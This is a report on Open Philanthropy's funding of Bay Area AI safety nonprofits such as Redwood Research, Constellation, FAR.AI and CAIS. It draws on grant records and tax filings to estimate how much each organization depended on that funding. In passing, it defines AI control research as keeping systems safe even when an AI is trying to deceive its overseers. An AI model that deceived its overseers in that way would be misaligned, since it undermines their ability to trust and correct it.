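# Open Philanthropy's Funding of the Berkeley and San Francisco AI Safety Organizations

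## Open Philanthropy and the organizations it funded

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a San Francisco organization that studies charitable causes and advises wealthy donors on grants. Most of the money it has directed came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. One of its causes is AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to prevent advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, either through human misuse or by acting against their makers' intentions. Several AI safety nonprofits started in Berkeley and San Francisco between 2021 and 2023, and Open Philanthropy became an early funder of most of them.

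### The grantmaker and its donors

Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation, Good Ventures. A foundation of its size usually hires its own program staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy center at Stanford University, that the couple instead joined with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to build a separate project whose research other donors could also use. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014. GiveWell (2017) dates the project's independence to June 2017.

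For years that independence was mostly organizational. Coefficient Giving's communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history the organization had worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Other donors arrived late. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from them in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 through mid-November, compared with a total of over $4 billion since its founding. An Open Philanthropy grant from the years when the Bay Area nonprofits were starting can therefore reasonably be treated as Moskovitz and Tuna's money unless the record names another donor.

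Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the new name on 18 November 2025 and at the same time turned its programs into funds that other donors can join. In the announcement, the organization claims that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" beginning in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The claim may well be right, but the announcement is weak evidence for it because the organization was describing its own record while inviting new donors.

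### How a grant comes about

A grant usually starts with one employee, the grant investigator, who finds a promising person or organization and has a first conversation with them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator then writes a short case for senior colleagues and, if they agree, looks into the proposal more closely. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then sends a fuller write-up to their manager and the leadership, who usually decide within a week or two. A renewal that is not much larger than the last grant may skip the opening stage, and some senior staff can recommend grants from a small pool of money outside the standard approval process.

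Coefficient Giving, which employs the investigator, generally does not pay the grant itself. It sends a formal recommendation to a funding partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, or a donor-advised fund (an account inside a public charity, from which the donor proposes grants) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. The partner carries out legal checks and makes the final decision. In practice it almost never refuses. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving has conditionally approved were paid, and in most of the exceptions the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone. The word "recommended", which appears on nearly every grant page, therefore describes a legal arrangement, and the decision is in practice made before the partner receives the recommendation.

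Adding Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' grant lists together can count the same grant twice. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* entry records $3,000,000 in June 2023 for an office in Berkeley, and Good Ventures' *Constellation* entry records the same $3,000,000, with the same description, in May. The choice of payer also matters for tax purposes, because US nonprofits generally have to show that they draw on public support. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that its grants count toward that test when they come through either donor-advised fund, but not when the Good Ventures Foundation pays. A recipient could therefore depend heavily on one couple's fortune and still appear, in its tax filings, to have broad public support.

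In the early years, the donor was more directly involved in grant decisions. Open Philanthropy wrote before 2017 that an investigator needed sign-off from both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director. An update in March 2017 relaxed this requirement to what the staff called the 50/40/10 rule. At least half of a program officer's grantmaking had to go to grants whose rationale Tuna and Karnofsky understood and agreed with. Up to another 40% could go to grants that they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10% didn't have to meet either condition but was still subject to some basic risk checks.

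The same account helps explain how organizations only months old could get large sums. Open Philanthropy looked for especially competent people or groups who were short of money, even if their idea was only reasonable, and for projects that would fill a gap in a field. It did not ask for a track record or for evidence that anyone could check. It also wanted few people involved in each decision, on the theory that a well-informed investigator would make better bets than a committee. That theory is plausible for a small technical field, but it means that a few people decide which organizations exist, and in a small field they are likely to know the applicants. Coefficient Giving now requires investigators to tell their manager and other approvers about any conflict of interest. Its lawyers may then recommend disclosure, an independent reviewer or the investigator's withdrawal from the case.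 These rules do not show how well conflicts were handled for particular grants in 2021.

Coefficient Giving oversees grants lightly after paying them. By default it doesn't ask for a formal written report, and the investigator checks in by call or questionnaire, commonly every six months. It looks more closely when a grant nears its end and the recipient wants another.

### General support, project grants and exit grants

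General support is money that the recipient may spend on any part of its work. Open Philanthropy's early grants to Redwood Research, one of the Berkeley nonprofits, were general support. Open Philanthropy described Redwood as "a new research institution", named Nick Beckstead as the grant investigator, and did not tie the money to a project. A project grant pays for something specific, such as the Constellation office in 2023. The difference matters most when plans change. A recipient that has not used up a restricted grant by its end date must ask for an extension or return the rest, while a recipient of general support can spend it on whatever it decides to do next. General support also covers salaries and rent, so losing it threatens more than one research project.

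An exit grant is a last grant that gives the recipient time to find other funders or to wind something down. The clearest explanation in the grant records comes from outside AI. Longterm Wiki's *New Incentives* entry reproduces the record of a $368,587 award to a charity that paid women to give birth in health facilities. Of that, $205,024 was an exit grant to help close the program, and the other $163,563 paid for a pilot of another program, which offered cash for routine immunization. So a funder can give an exit grant for one program and still support the organization that runs it.

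### The Berkeley center of 2016

Before 2021, Open Philanthropy tried to build up AI safety partly by establishing it within a university. In 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to the University of California, Berkeley, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, was to lead the center with colleagues from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Its likely research topics included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, and how to infer human values when people behave inconsistently.

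Open Philanthropy said a center would make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps move into it, let those already working on it spend more time on it, and establish the topic within mainstream machine learning. Its staff had been studying how philanthropists build new fields and had the impression that the successful ones very often funded academic centers. They also thought Russell was more focused on the risks that concerned them than any comparably senior academic they knew of.

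Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defense research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Open Philanthropy's grant was more than two and a half times the total of all three. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a center without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, while Russell thought the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's staff forecast a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers.

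Open Philanthropy explained few of its later grants this fully. By March 2017 it no longer wrote about every grant in detail, and its public description of Redwood's first grants is a few sentences long. In both cases the recipient's staff reviewed the text before publication, so neither text is a good source of criticism.

### Independent nonprofits after 2021

From 2021, the typical new recipient was a nonprofit outside any university, with its own board and payroll. Open Philanthropy still funded academics, and it had supported independent groups before. But the people who would once have been candidates for a university center were now starting organizations, several of them within a few miles of Russell's center.

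Redwood Research began in Berkeley in 2021. Nate Thomas co-founded it and ran it for two years, according to Redwood's biography of him. Buck Shlegeris, who has worked there since mid-2021, is now chief executive. Redwood does experimental research and is best known for its work on AI control, which means ways of monitoring and restricting an AI system so that it stays safe to use even if it is trying to deceive the people in charge of it.

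Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, started as a project of Redwood and was still one when Open Philanthropy made the office grant in June 2023. Open Philanthropy's later grant page, *Constellation General Support*, calls it an independent research center. Thomas went from running Redwood to running Constellation. Today the center belongs to a separate nonprofit, the Constellation Institute, which hosts researchers from many organizations and runs fellowships and an incubator for new organizations. Constellation lists Nicole Ross, who previously worked at Coefficient Giving, as its interim chief executive.

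The Alignment Research Center (ARC) dates from the same spring. Paul Christiano (2021), in *Announcing the alignment research center*, wrote on 27 April that he was now working on it full-time. He had previously led the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models, or getting them to do what people intend. ARC does theoretical research, and in early 2022 it still had only two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, according to its notice *ARC is hiring!* It now works on mathematical methods for analyzing the insides of neural networks.

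METR began as ARC Evals, a team within ARC. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist, founded it to test what advanced AI models can do, particularly when they act on their own over many steps. METR's *Updates* date the announcement that the team would leave ARC to 19 September 2023 and the new name to 4 December 2023. They describe 2023 as its first full year of operation, which puts the start of the work in 2022. METR's funding also differs from that of its neighbors. On its list of supporters, METR credits its first large institutional funding to The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, and does not name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving.

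These two organizational ties make it harder to tell which work each grant funded. General support for Redwood could also pay for Constellation while the two were one organization, and general support for ARC could likewise pay for its testing team. The work of an organization founded in 2023 may therefore have been funded before then.

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI, also in Berkeley, in 2022 to do technical research on making AI systems robust and secure. It runs events and other programs for the wider field as well. According to its disclosure page, *We are committed to transparency*, it spent most of that year as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, an existing charity that handled its legal and financial affairs. It became an independent nonprofit in October. Gleave is a direct link to the earlier period because he took his doctorate at Berkeley under Russell. He has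 had the sort of career the 2016 grant was supposed to produce, though one career is not enough to establish that the grant worked.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is in San Francisco. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022, and Hendrycks directs it. CAIS does its own research but puts a good part of its effort into supporting other people's. According to its *Work overview*, it provides researchers with computing power, funding and teaching materials, and organizes workshops and competitions.

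AI Impacts, which began in 2014 under Katja Grace, is older than the other organizations and an exception to the pattern. It had Open Philanthropy funding by 2016, the year of the grant to Russell's center, so Open Philanthropy was supporting small independent groups well before the wave of 2021. AI Impacts studies questions about the future of AI, such as when machines might match human abilities, and has become known for its large surveys of AI researchers.

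Two other funders come up repeatedly in these organizations' histories. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and ended when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reports that Redwood received its SFF money but never received its FTX grant.

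## What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy published about $102 million in grants to these organizations between December 2016 and September 2025. About 85% of it went to Redwood, Constellation and FAR.AI. METR has no known published grant. The total excludes another $12 million that FAR.AI received to fund other people's work.

Most rows in the table below come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The rest come from Longterm Wiki, a site that copies the funder's database. Some grant pages have no date, but the date often appears on the page for the recipient's next grant, because Open Philanthropy usually mentioned when it had last given support.

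| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | 2021 | $9,420,000 | General support (four grants) | Open Philanthropy |
| Redwood | August 2022 | $10,700,000 | General support, 18 months | Open Philanthropy |
| Redwood | 2023 | $5,300,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Constellation | June 2023 | $3,000,000 | Berkeley office | Open Philanthropy |
| Constellation | 2024 | $3,200,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
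| Constellation | June 2024 | $16,750,000 | Programs and operating costs (two grants) | Good Ventures |
| CAIS | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CAIS | 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop, prizes | Open Philanthropy |
| CAIS | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support | Good Ventures |
| CAIS | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant, about one year | Open Philanthropy |
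| ARC | March 2022 | $265,000 | General support | Longterm Wiki |
| ARC | November 2022 | $1,250,000 | General support, two years | Good Ventures |
| AI Impacts | December 2016 | $32,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts | 2018 | $100,000 | General support, two years | Longterm Wiki |
| AI Impacts | 2020 | $50,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts | June 2022 | $364,893 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
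| AI Impacts | After June 2022 | $345,000 | Expert survey on AI progress | Longterm Wiki |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | $620,000 | General support, two years | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI, to 2023 | October 2021 | $425,800 | Language model projects | Longterm Wiki |
| FAR.AI, to 2023 | After October 2021 | $463,693 | Language model projects, 18 months | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI, to 2023 | December 2022 | $625,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
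| FAR.AI, to 2023 | No date | $50,000 | Interpretability research | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI, to 2023 | March 2023 | $280,000 | FAR Labs office | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI, to 2023 | July 2023 | $460,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI, to 2023 | 2023 | $166,500 | Two-day alignment workshop | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI, 2024–2025 | January 2024 | $645,750 | Alignment research projects | Open Philanthropy |
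| FAR.AI, 2024–2025 | April 2024 | $2,160,000 | General support, three years | Good Ventures |
| FAR.AI, 2024–2025 | April 2024 | $1,800,000 | Events and outreach, two years | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI, 2024–2025 | 2024 | $1,700,000 | FAR Labs office, three years | Good Ventures |
| FAR.AI, 2024–2025 | July 2024 | $680,000 | Alignment research projects | Longterm Wiki |
| FAR.AI, 2024–2025 | September 2025 | $28,675,000 | Expansion of research and governance work, three years | Longterm Wiki |
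| FAR.AI (not counted) | June 2024 | $12,000,000 | Grants to others | Longterm Wiki |

### Where most of the money went

Redwood received $25.42 million from 2021 to 2023, all of it as general support. The August 2022 grant covered 18 months at about $7.1 million a year, more than six times the yearly average of the 2016 grant for Russell's center. Redwood received its next grant, $5.3 million, in 2023, before those 18 months were up. It was half the size of the August 2022 grant, but Open Philanthropy did not state how long it expected the money to last, so yearly funding may not have been cut. Constellation also received its own grant in June 2023, which would have taken some office costs off Redwood's general budget.

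Constellation's grants total $22.95 million, nearly as much as Redwood's, and almost three-quarters of that came in June 2024. Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* lists research, alignment workshops, residencies and fellowships among the uses of the June 2024 money. The grant a year earlier was for an office. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* mentions in brackets that some of the funder's staff worked there, in a building used by people from roughly 20 organizations. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for a workplace that its employees shared with potential grant applicants. It disclosed this arrangement but did not say whether any of those employees had a part in the grant decision.

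CAIS received $12.49 million, nearly all of it within eleven months. Two general support grants, in November 2022 and April 2023, made up $9.19 million of that. Another $1.43 million funded a fellowship for philosophers working on AI safety, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems hold up against inputs meant to fool them) and competition prizes at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Six months after the April grant, Open Philanthropy made the exit grant of $1.87 million, which it expected to provide about a year of "operational support". It published no reason for leaving, and CAIS outlasted the grant. If $1.87 million covered all of CAIS's running costs for a year, the two general support grants would have covered nearly five years. More likely, the exit grant was meant to cover only part of the budget, or the general support grants also paid for large items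 such as computing power.

ARC and AI Impacts each received a little over $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy lists only two grants to ARC, made eight months apart. The larger one came to $625,000 a year, less than a tenth of Redwood's annual funding at the time. ARC had only two researchers at the start of 2022, so it probably didn't need much money.

AI Impacts reached the same total over seven years and six grants. Its $100,000 in 2018 came through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's copy of the record lists it as a discretionary grant, so it probably bypassed the standard approval process. By 2023 AI Impacts was receiving $310,000 a year in general support, which is still small compared with the rest of the table.

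FAR.AI's grants through 2023 totaled only about $2.47 million, more than half of it for particular projects, events or the office. In 2024 Open Philanthropy awarded it nearly $7 million for its own work, much of it spread over two or three years. The September 2025 grant was three times as large as all the earlier grants combined. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists the grant's purposes as a bigger technical team, internships and fellowships, and a new governance team. FAR.AI presented its 2025 commitments as coming from a diverse group of funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

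That grant brings FAR.AI's total to $38.13 million, the highest of the group. The true figure is probably higher, since the September 2025 entry also mentions support in April 2025 that is missing from the table. But the ranking depends heavily on the cutoff date. Redwood was the main recipient while the Bay Area groups were starting. By the end of 2023, it had received more than half of everything awarded to these organizations, while FAR.AI had received about 5%.

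According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*, the $12 million grant of June 2024 supported FAR.AI's own grantmaking in technical AI safety, so it doesn't belong in FAR.AI's total. Counting it as FAR.AI's income would inflate the total by almost a third. Open Philanthropy may also have funded researchers who don't appear in its database, because FAR.AI made the final grants.

METR is the exception. Its early work inside ARC could have drawn on ARC's grants, but those totaled only $1.515 million, so no more than that could have reached METR this way. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the organization's first large institutional funding in October 2024, about ten months after it took its present name.

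### Was Open Philanthropy a founding funder?

A founding funder pays to start an organization or to carry it through its first year. Open Philanthropy clearly did this for Redwood, making four grants worth $9.42 million in the year Redwood began. SFF also funded Redwood early on, but a new group of this kind could not easily have replaced a sum as large as Open Philanthropy's.

The description also fits Constellation, though indirectly. Constellation began inside Redwood when unrestricted grants provided most of Redwood's funding. Before Constellation became a separate organization, Open Philanthropy, its main early backer, had paid for the office and supported it for at least a year.

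FAR.AI's history is messier. In October 2021, before FAR.AI existed, Open Philanthropy awarded $425,800 for work led by Ethan Perez, who planned to hire four engineers to study misalignment in language models. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Language Model Misalignment* now lists FAR.AI as the recipient, but somebody must have added that name later. Perez's next grant went to the Fund for Alignment Research, which became FAR.AI. The first general support came in December 2022, two months after FAR.AI became an independent nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* gives the amount as $625,000. It is fair to call Open Philanthropy a "founding funder" of FAR.AI, though its early support was smaller than Redwood's.

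CAIS also began in 2022, and Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* shows that it had its first $5.16 million by November. That makes Open Philanthropy a very large first-year funder. It is less certain that Open Philanthropy funded CAIS from the start. Somebody paid for the months before November, but the grant records have nothing from that time, so "early funder" is the safer term.

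Open Philanthropy was not ARC's founding funder. Christiano was working there full-time by April 2021, and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support* dates the first grant, for $265,000, to March 2022, so ARC must have covered its first eleven months some other way. AI Impacts had existed for about two years before it received its first Open Philanthropy grant, for $32,000. There is no published Open Philanthropy grant to METR.

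### What the records leave out

Redwood's early grants have no published breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much went to Constellation. Redwood's $25.42 million probably overstates what it had for its own research, and Constellation's $22.95 million leaves out whatever Redwood had already spent on Constellation. The combined figure of $48.37 million is more reliable than either figure alone.

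Even the 2021 amount is uncertain. Open Philanthropy lists four grants worth $9.42 million, while Good Ventures lists two worth $8.79 million, and neither explains the $630,000 difference. Their descriptions are nearly identical. The Good Ventures page may date from before Open Philanthropy added two small grants to the entry, or another funding partner may have paid those two grants.

Grant amounts can change long after an award. Open Philanthropy once listed $2.4 million for alignment research projects at FAR.AI under Perez's mentorship. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists what appears to be the same award at $680,000 and notes that the amount changed in September 2025. Nobody published a reason, but FAR.AI may have needed less than planned, or the projects may have moved elsewhere. Anyone working from the older page would overstate FAR.AI's funding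 by $1.72 million. Open Philanthropy also revised AI Impacts' survey grant and FAR.AI's 2024 general support grant, but those entries no longer show the earlier amounts.

Yearly totals are unreliable because a grant for several years appears under a single date. FAR.AI's latest grant, $28.675 million for three years of work, falls entirely in 2025. Payment may also come later than the award. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which draws on tax filings, lists CAIS's November 2022 grant under 2023. Comparing grants with an organization's income requires averaging over several years. Otherwise, the organization will seem permanently dependent on Open Philanthropy in a year with a large grant and seem to have suddenly lost funding the next.

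Searching the database by topic causes a different error, because a count limited to the AI risk heading would miss about a quarter of the total in the table. Open Philanthropy filed at least $25.4 million under other headings, most of it under one for building up the community that works on global catastrophes. The $25.4 million includes Constellation's $3 million for the office and its $16.75 million from June 2024, as well as three of FAR.AI's 2024 grants.

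Open Philanthropy deliberately kept its published reasons for most grants short. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline. He thought public explanations brought in little useful criticism because the people best able to criticize a grant already knew the field. He also worried about harassment and about helping opponents anticipate what recipients would do.

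Some of this is reasonable, but it means outsiders must rely on a small group of insiders to notice mistakes. It also affects how far readers can rely on the published grant descriptions. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* explains that communications staff drafted them and the grant investigator approved them. The investigator could then send them to the recipient, who sometimes suggested corrections. The investigator's original case for the grant, including any doubts, stayed internal. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* makes clear that since mid-2025 most grants have not had even a short summary.

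Open Philanthropy published "almost all" of its grants but withheld some for safety, to keep opponents from learning a recipient's plans, or because the recipient wanted privacy. An empty search result for METR does not prove that it never received a grant, but a hidden grant is unlikely because METR's own list of supporters also omits Open Philanthropy. Unpublished grants could leave a larger gap in the records for the field as a whole. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates from public entries that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, across 226 grants, but its compiler does not know how much more Coefficient Giving gave privately.

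The table has no grants from 2026. Coefficient Giving typically takes a few months to publish an entry and sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant, so recent awards may be missing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving will give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, so at least one of these organizations has probably received more funding.

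## How much of each organization's income came from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy supplied about four-fifths of Redwood's income from 2021 to 2023, when Redwood's income also paid for Constellation. It supplied about three-fifths of FAR.AI's income through 2024, or two-fifths excluding the money FAR.AI received to fund other people's work. It supplied at most an eighth of ARC's 2023 income and has made no known grants to METR.

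| Organization | Period | Total income | Open Philanthropy grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, including Constellation | 2021–2023 | $35.99 million | $28.42 million | 79% |
| CAIS | 2022–2023 | At least $19.0 million | $12.49 million | At most 66% |
| CAIS | 2024 | $10.2 million | At most $1.87 million | At most 18% |
| FAR.AI, all income | 2022–2024 | $33.88 million | $20.57 million | 61% |
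| FAR.AI, without regranting | 2022–2024 | $21.88 million | $8.57 million | 39% |
| ARC | 2023 | $10.04 million | $0.63–1.25 million | 6–12% |
| AI Impacts | 2016–2023 | $1.84 million in known grants | $1.51 million | 82% |
| METR | 2024 | $13.64 million | None published | None known |

### Reading income from tax filings

A US nonprofit's yearly tax return, Form 990, gives its total income but usually not its donors. Private foundations must name their recipients, so Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* lists some of the grants included in these organizations' income. Dividing an organization's total grants from Open Philanthropy by its total income over the same period gives an estimate of its dependence.

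A single year's income can mislead as much as a single year's grants, because nonprofits that use accrual accounting generally record an unconditional pledge in full when the donor makes it, even if it funds three years of work. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, Redwood took in $22,060 in 2024 and spent $2.92 million. It was spending earlier grants, most of them from Open Philanthropy, so its 2024 income understates how much it depended on Open Philanthropy.

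Good Ventures Foundation's return does not list all of Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood. The foundation reported one payment to Redwood between July 2022 and June 2023, the $3 million for the co-working space. Redwood's largest grant, the $10.7 million of August 2022, is not among that year's payments, so a donor-advised fund probably paid it.

### Redwood and Constellation

By spring 2023, outsiders knew of about $20 million that Redwood had received from Open Philanthropy and $1.27 million from SFF. Open Philanthropy's share of that total was about 94%. The FTX Future Fund had also promised Redwood $6.6 million, which never arrived. If it had, Open Philanthropy's share would have been about 72%.

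The filings point to a lower share. Redwood reported $25.87 million in contributions for 2021 and 2022, about $4.6 million more than outsiders knew about. Open Philanthropy's published grants for those years total $20.12 million, or 78% of those contributions. The FTX money would have lowered the share to 62%.

Nearly all of the unexplained income dates from 2021. Redwood reported $13.9 million that year, and Open Philanthropy's published grants account for only $9.42 million. The other $4.48 million could have come from another donor or from grants that Open Philanthropy never published. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's $10.7 million and SFF's $1.27 million add up almost exactly to the $11.97 million Redwood reported, assuming the SFF money arrived that year. If Open Philanthropy also gave the missing $4.48 million, it provided 95% of Redwood's income over the two years. The original 94% figure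 may be about right, but the published grants account for only 78%.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $5.3 million in general support and $3 million for the Constellation office. Including that year changes Open Philanthropy's share of Redwood's income only slightly, to 79% over three years. Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood for its own staff's use of the building. Some of the $343,734 in program income that Redwood reported for 2023 may be this rent, but the amount is too small to affect the share much.

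These figures cover Redwood and Constellation together and cannot be separated using the filings. Constellation received its $19.95 million in 2024 grants after the period they cover. The share of Constellation's income that came from those grants cannot be calculated without its total income.

### FAR.AI and AI Impacts

FAR.AI became much more dependent on Open Philanthropy as it grew. *Far AI Inc*, an entry in a nonprofit directory, lists its reported income for 2022 as $1.51 million. Open Philanthropy's first general support grant, $625,000, was 41% of that. Another $300,000 came from FAR.AI's former fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, which had received Open Philanthropy money for Ethan Perez's language model work. If the $300,000 was part of that money, Open Philanthropy's share of FAR.AI's 2022 income was 61%.

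FAR.AI's income rose to about $8.08 million in 2023, calculated from the year-on-year change in Siviq, a database of nonprofit finances. Open Philanthropy's published grants for that year were about $1 million, or 12% of income. In 2024 income tripled to $24.29 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, and Open Philanthropy awarded FAR.AI almost $19 million, or 78% of income. Of that award money, $12 million was for regranting, so the table also gives the share without it.

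Open Philanthropy's share looks much smaller if payments are counted by the payer's name. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists $31.5 million in payments to FAR.AI from 14 funders, of which Good Ventures Foundation paid only $1.37 million, or 4%. The two largest payers are the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, both of which hold donor-advised funds that Open Philanthropy uses. The largest payment, $14.42 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, appears under 2025 with no original donor named. It was probably Open Philanthropy's money, because the $12 million for regranting and the alignment research award that Open Philanthropy once listed at $2.4 million, both from mid-2024, add up to $14.4 million.

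Crediting Open Philanthropy with everything that came through these funds would be just as wrong. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid FAR.AI $4.19 million in 2023, about four times Open Philanthropy's published grants for the year. Counting all of that money as Open Philanthropy's would raise its share of FAR.AI's 2023 income from 12% to 52%.

SFF may have been the larger funder that year. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists general support grants of $2 million and $1.1 million in January 2023, neither of which matches a published Open Philanthropy grant. The list does not name the funder, but the database often dates SFF's half-yearly rounds to January or July, so SFF is a reasonable guess. If that guess is correct, SFF gave FAR.AI about three times as much as Open Philanthropy did in FAR.AI's first full year.

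According to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts*, SFF recommended an $82,000 grant to AI Impacts in the first half of 2021, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb paid. Open Philanthropy had given AI Impacts $182,000 in the previous four and a half years, so SFF's one grant was substantial, though later Open Philanthropy grants were much larger. Open Philanthropy made six of the eight grants in the database, worth 82% of the total. The database is missing small donations, so Open Philanthropy's share of AI Impacts' income was probably somewhat lower.

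### ARC and METR

ARC had other large donors. It took in $10.04 million in 2023, according to Cause IQ, a nonprofit data service that also lists $1.85 million from Founders Pledge and $1.5 million from Effective Ventures Foundation USA. Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant equals 6% of the 2023 figure if spread over its two years, or 12% if counted entirely in 2023. Good Ventures Foundation also reported $3 million for the "Arc Research Institute" in Palo Alto, but that is an unrelated biomedical institute. Including that money would triple ARC's total from Open Philanthropy.

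Open Philanthropy's general support could have paid for part of ARC Evals, for which ARC hired six people in 2022, according to Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center*. The first grant, of $265,000, would have covered little, since it was less than the $365,792 that ARC paid Mark Xu, one of its two original researchers, in the same year. The $1.25 million grant could have covered much of the cost of a small team, but ARC has published no breakdown.

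ARC may also have passed on money after the split. It made one grant of $4.5 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*, and ended the year with half the assets it had at the start. The timing fits a transfer to its former team, but the recipient is unconfirmed. At most a minor part of the grant could have come from Open Philanthropy.

METR reported $13.64 million in income and $8.23 million in expenses for 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The Audacious Project, whose donors include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, raised about $38 million that year for Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, which is more than METR's 2024 income, so METR must have recorded at least part of it later.

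Besides the Audacious Project, METR credits individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute, and SFF. It doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy is absent. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but neither statement mentions Open Philanthropy. The list also doesn't rule out indirect support, because METR receives money from pooled funds, which combine many donors' contributions.

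### What happened when funding stopped

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Redwood lost $6.6 million it had been promised. ARC and CAIS had already been paid and had to decide whether to keep the money.

ARC had received $1.25 million from FTX and spent little of it. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and promised to return it. By 2024 it had returned the money, minus legal and administrative expenses. ARC called the decision straightforward because it had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". It did not name them, but Open Philanthropy awarded it exactly $1.25 million in the same month as the statement. Open Philanthropy described the grant as general support and did not mention FTX, but the matching amount and date make it likely that the grant replaced the FTX money.

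Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022. The payments came between May and September, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). FTX's new management asked CAIS to account for the money voluntarily, but CAIS refused. A phone call in August 2023 and emails in October failed to settle the matter, and FTX asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena.

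The estate's deadline for suing recipients was November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A recipient that had not been sued by then, and had not agreed to extend the deadline, should have been safe from later claims.

Open Philanthropy's $5.16 million grant to CAIS also dates from November 2022, but the evidence that it was meant to replace FTX money is weaker. The amounts do not match, and CAIS had already received the FTX money. Open Philanthropy's investigations typically took one to three months, so this one may have begun before FTX failed. The grant still gave CAIS money it could use if it had to repay FTX or lost further support.

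Open Philanthropy provided about 66% of CAIS's known income for 2022 and 2023. It awarded CAIS $12.49 million in grants in that period, and FTX's $6.5 million brings the known total to about $19 million. One claim puts Open Philanthropy's share at nearly half, but that would require at least another $6 million from other donors, which is possible but doesn't appear in the identified payments for those years. Counting only the $9.19 million that Good Ventures Foundation paid directly also gives a figure near half (48% of the known income), but it leaves out two Open Philanthropy grants.

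CAIS was well funded after Open Philanthropy's exit grant of October 2023. According to *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile by the data company Impala, it had $10.2 million in revenue in 2024 and an operating budget of $7.2 million, and no single funder provided half of its revenue. Even if CAIS recorded the whole exit grant in 2024, the grant would account for only 18% of that year's revenue.

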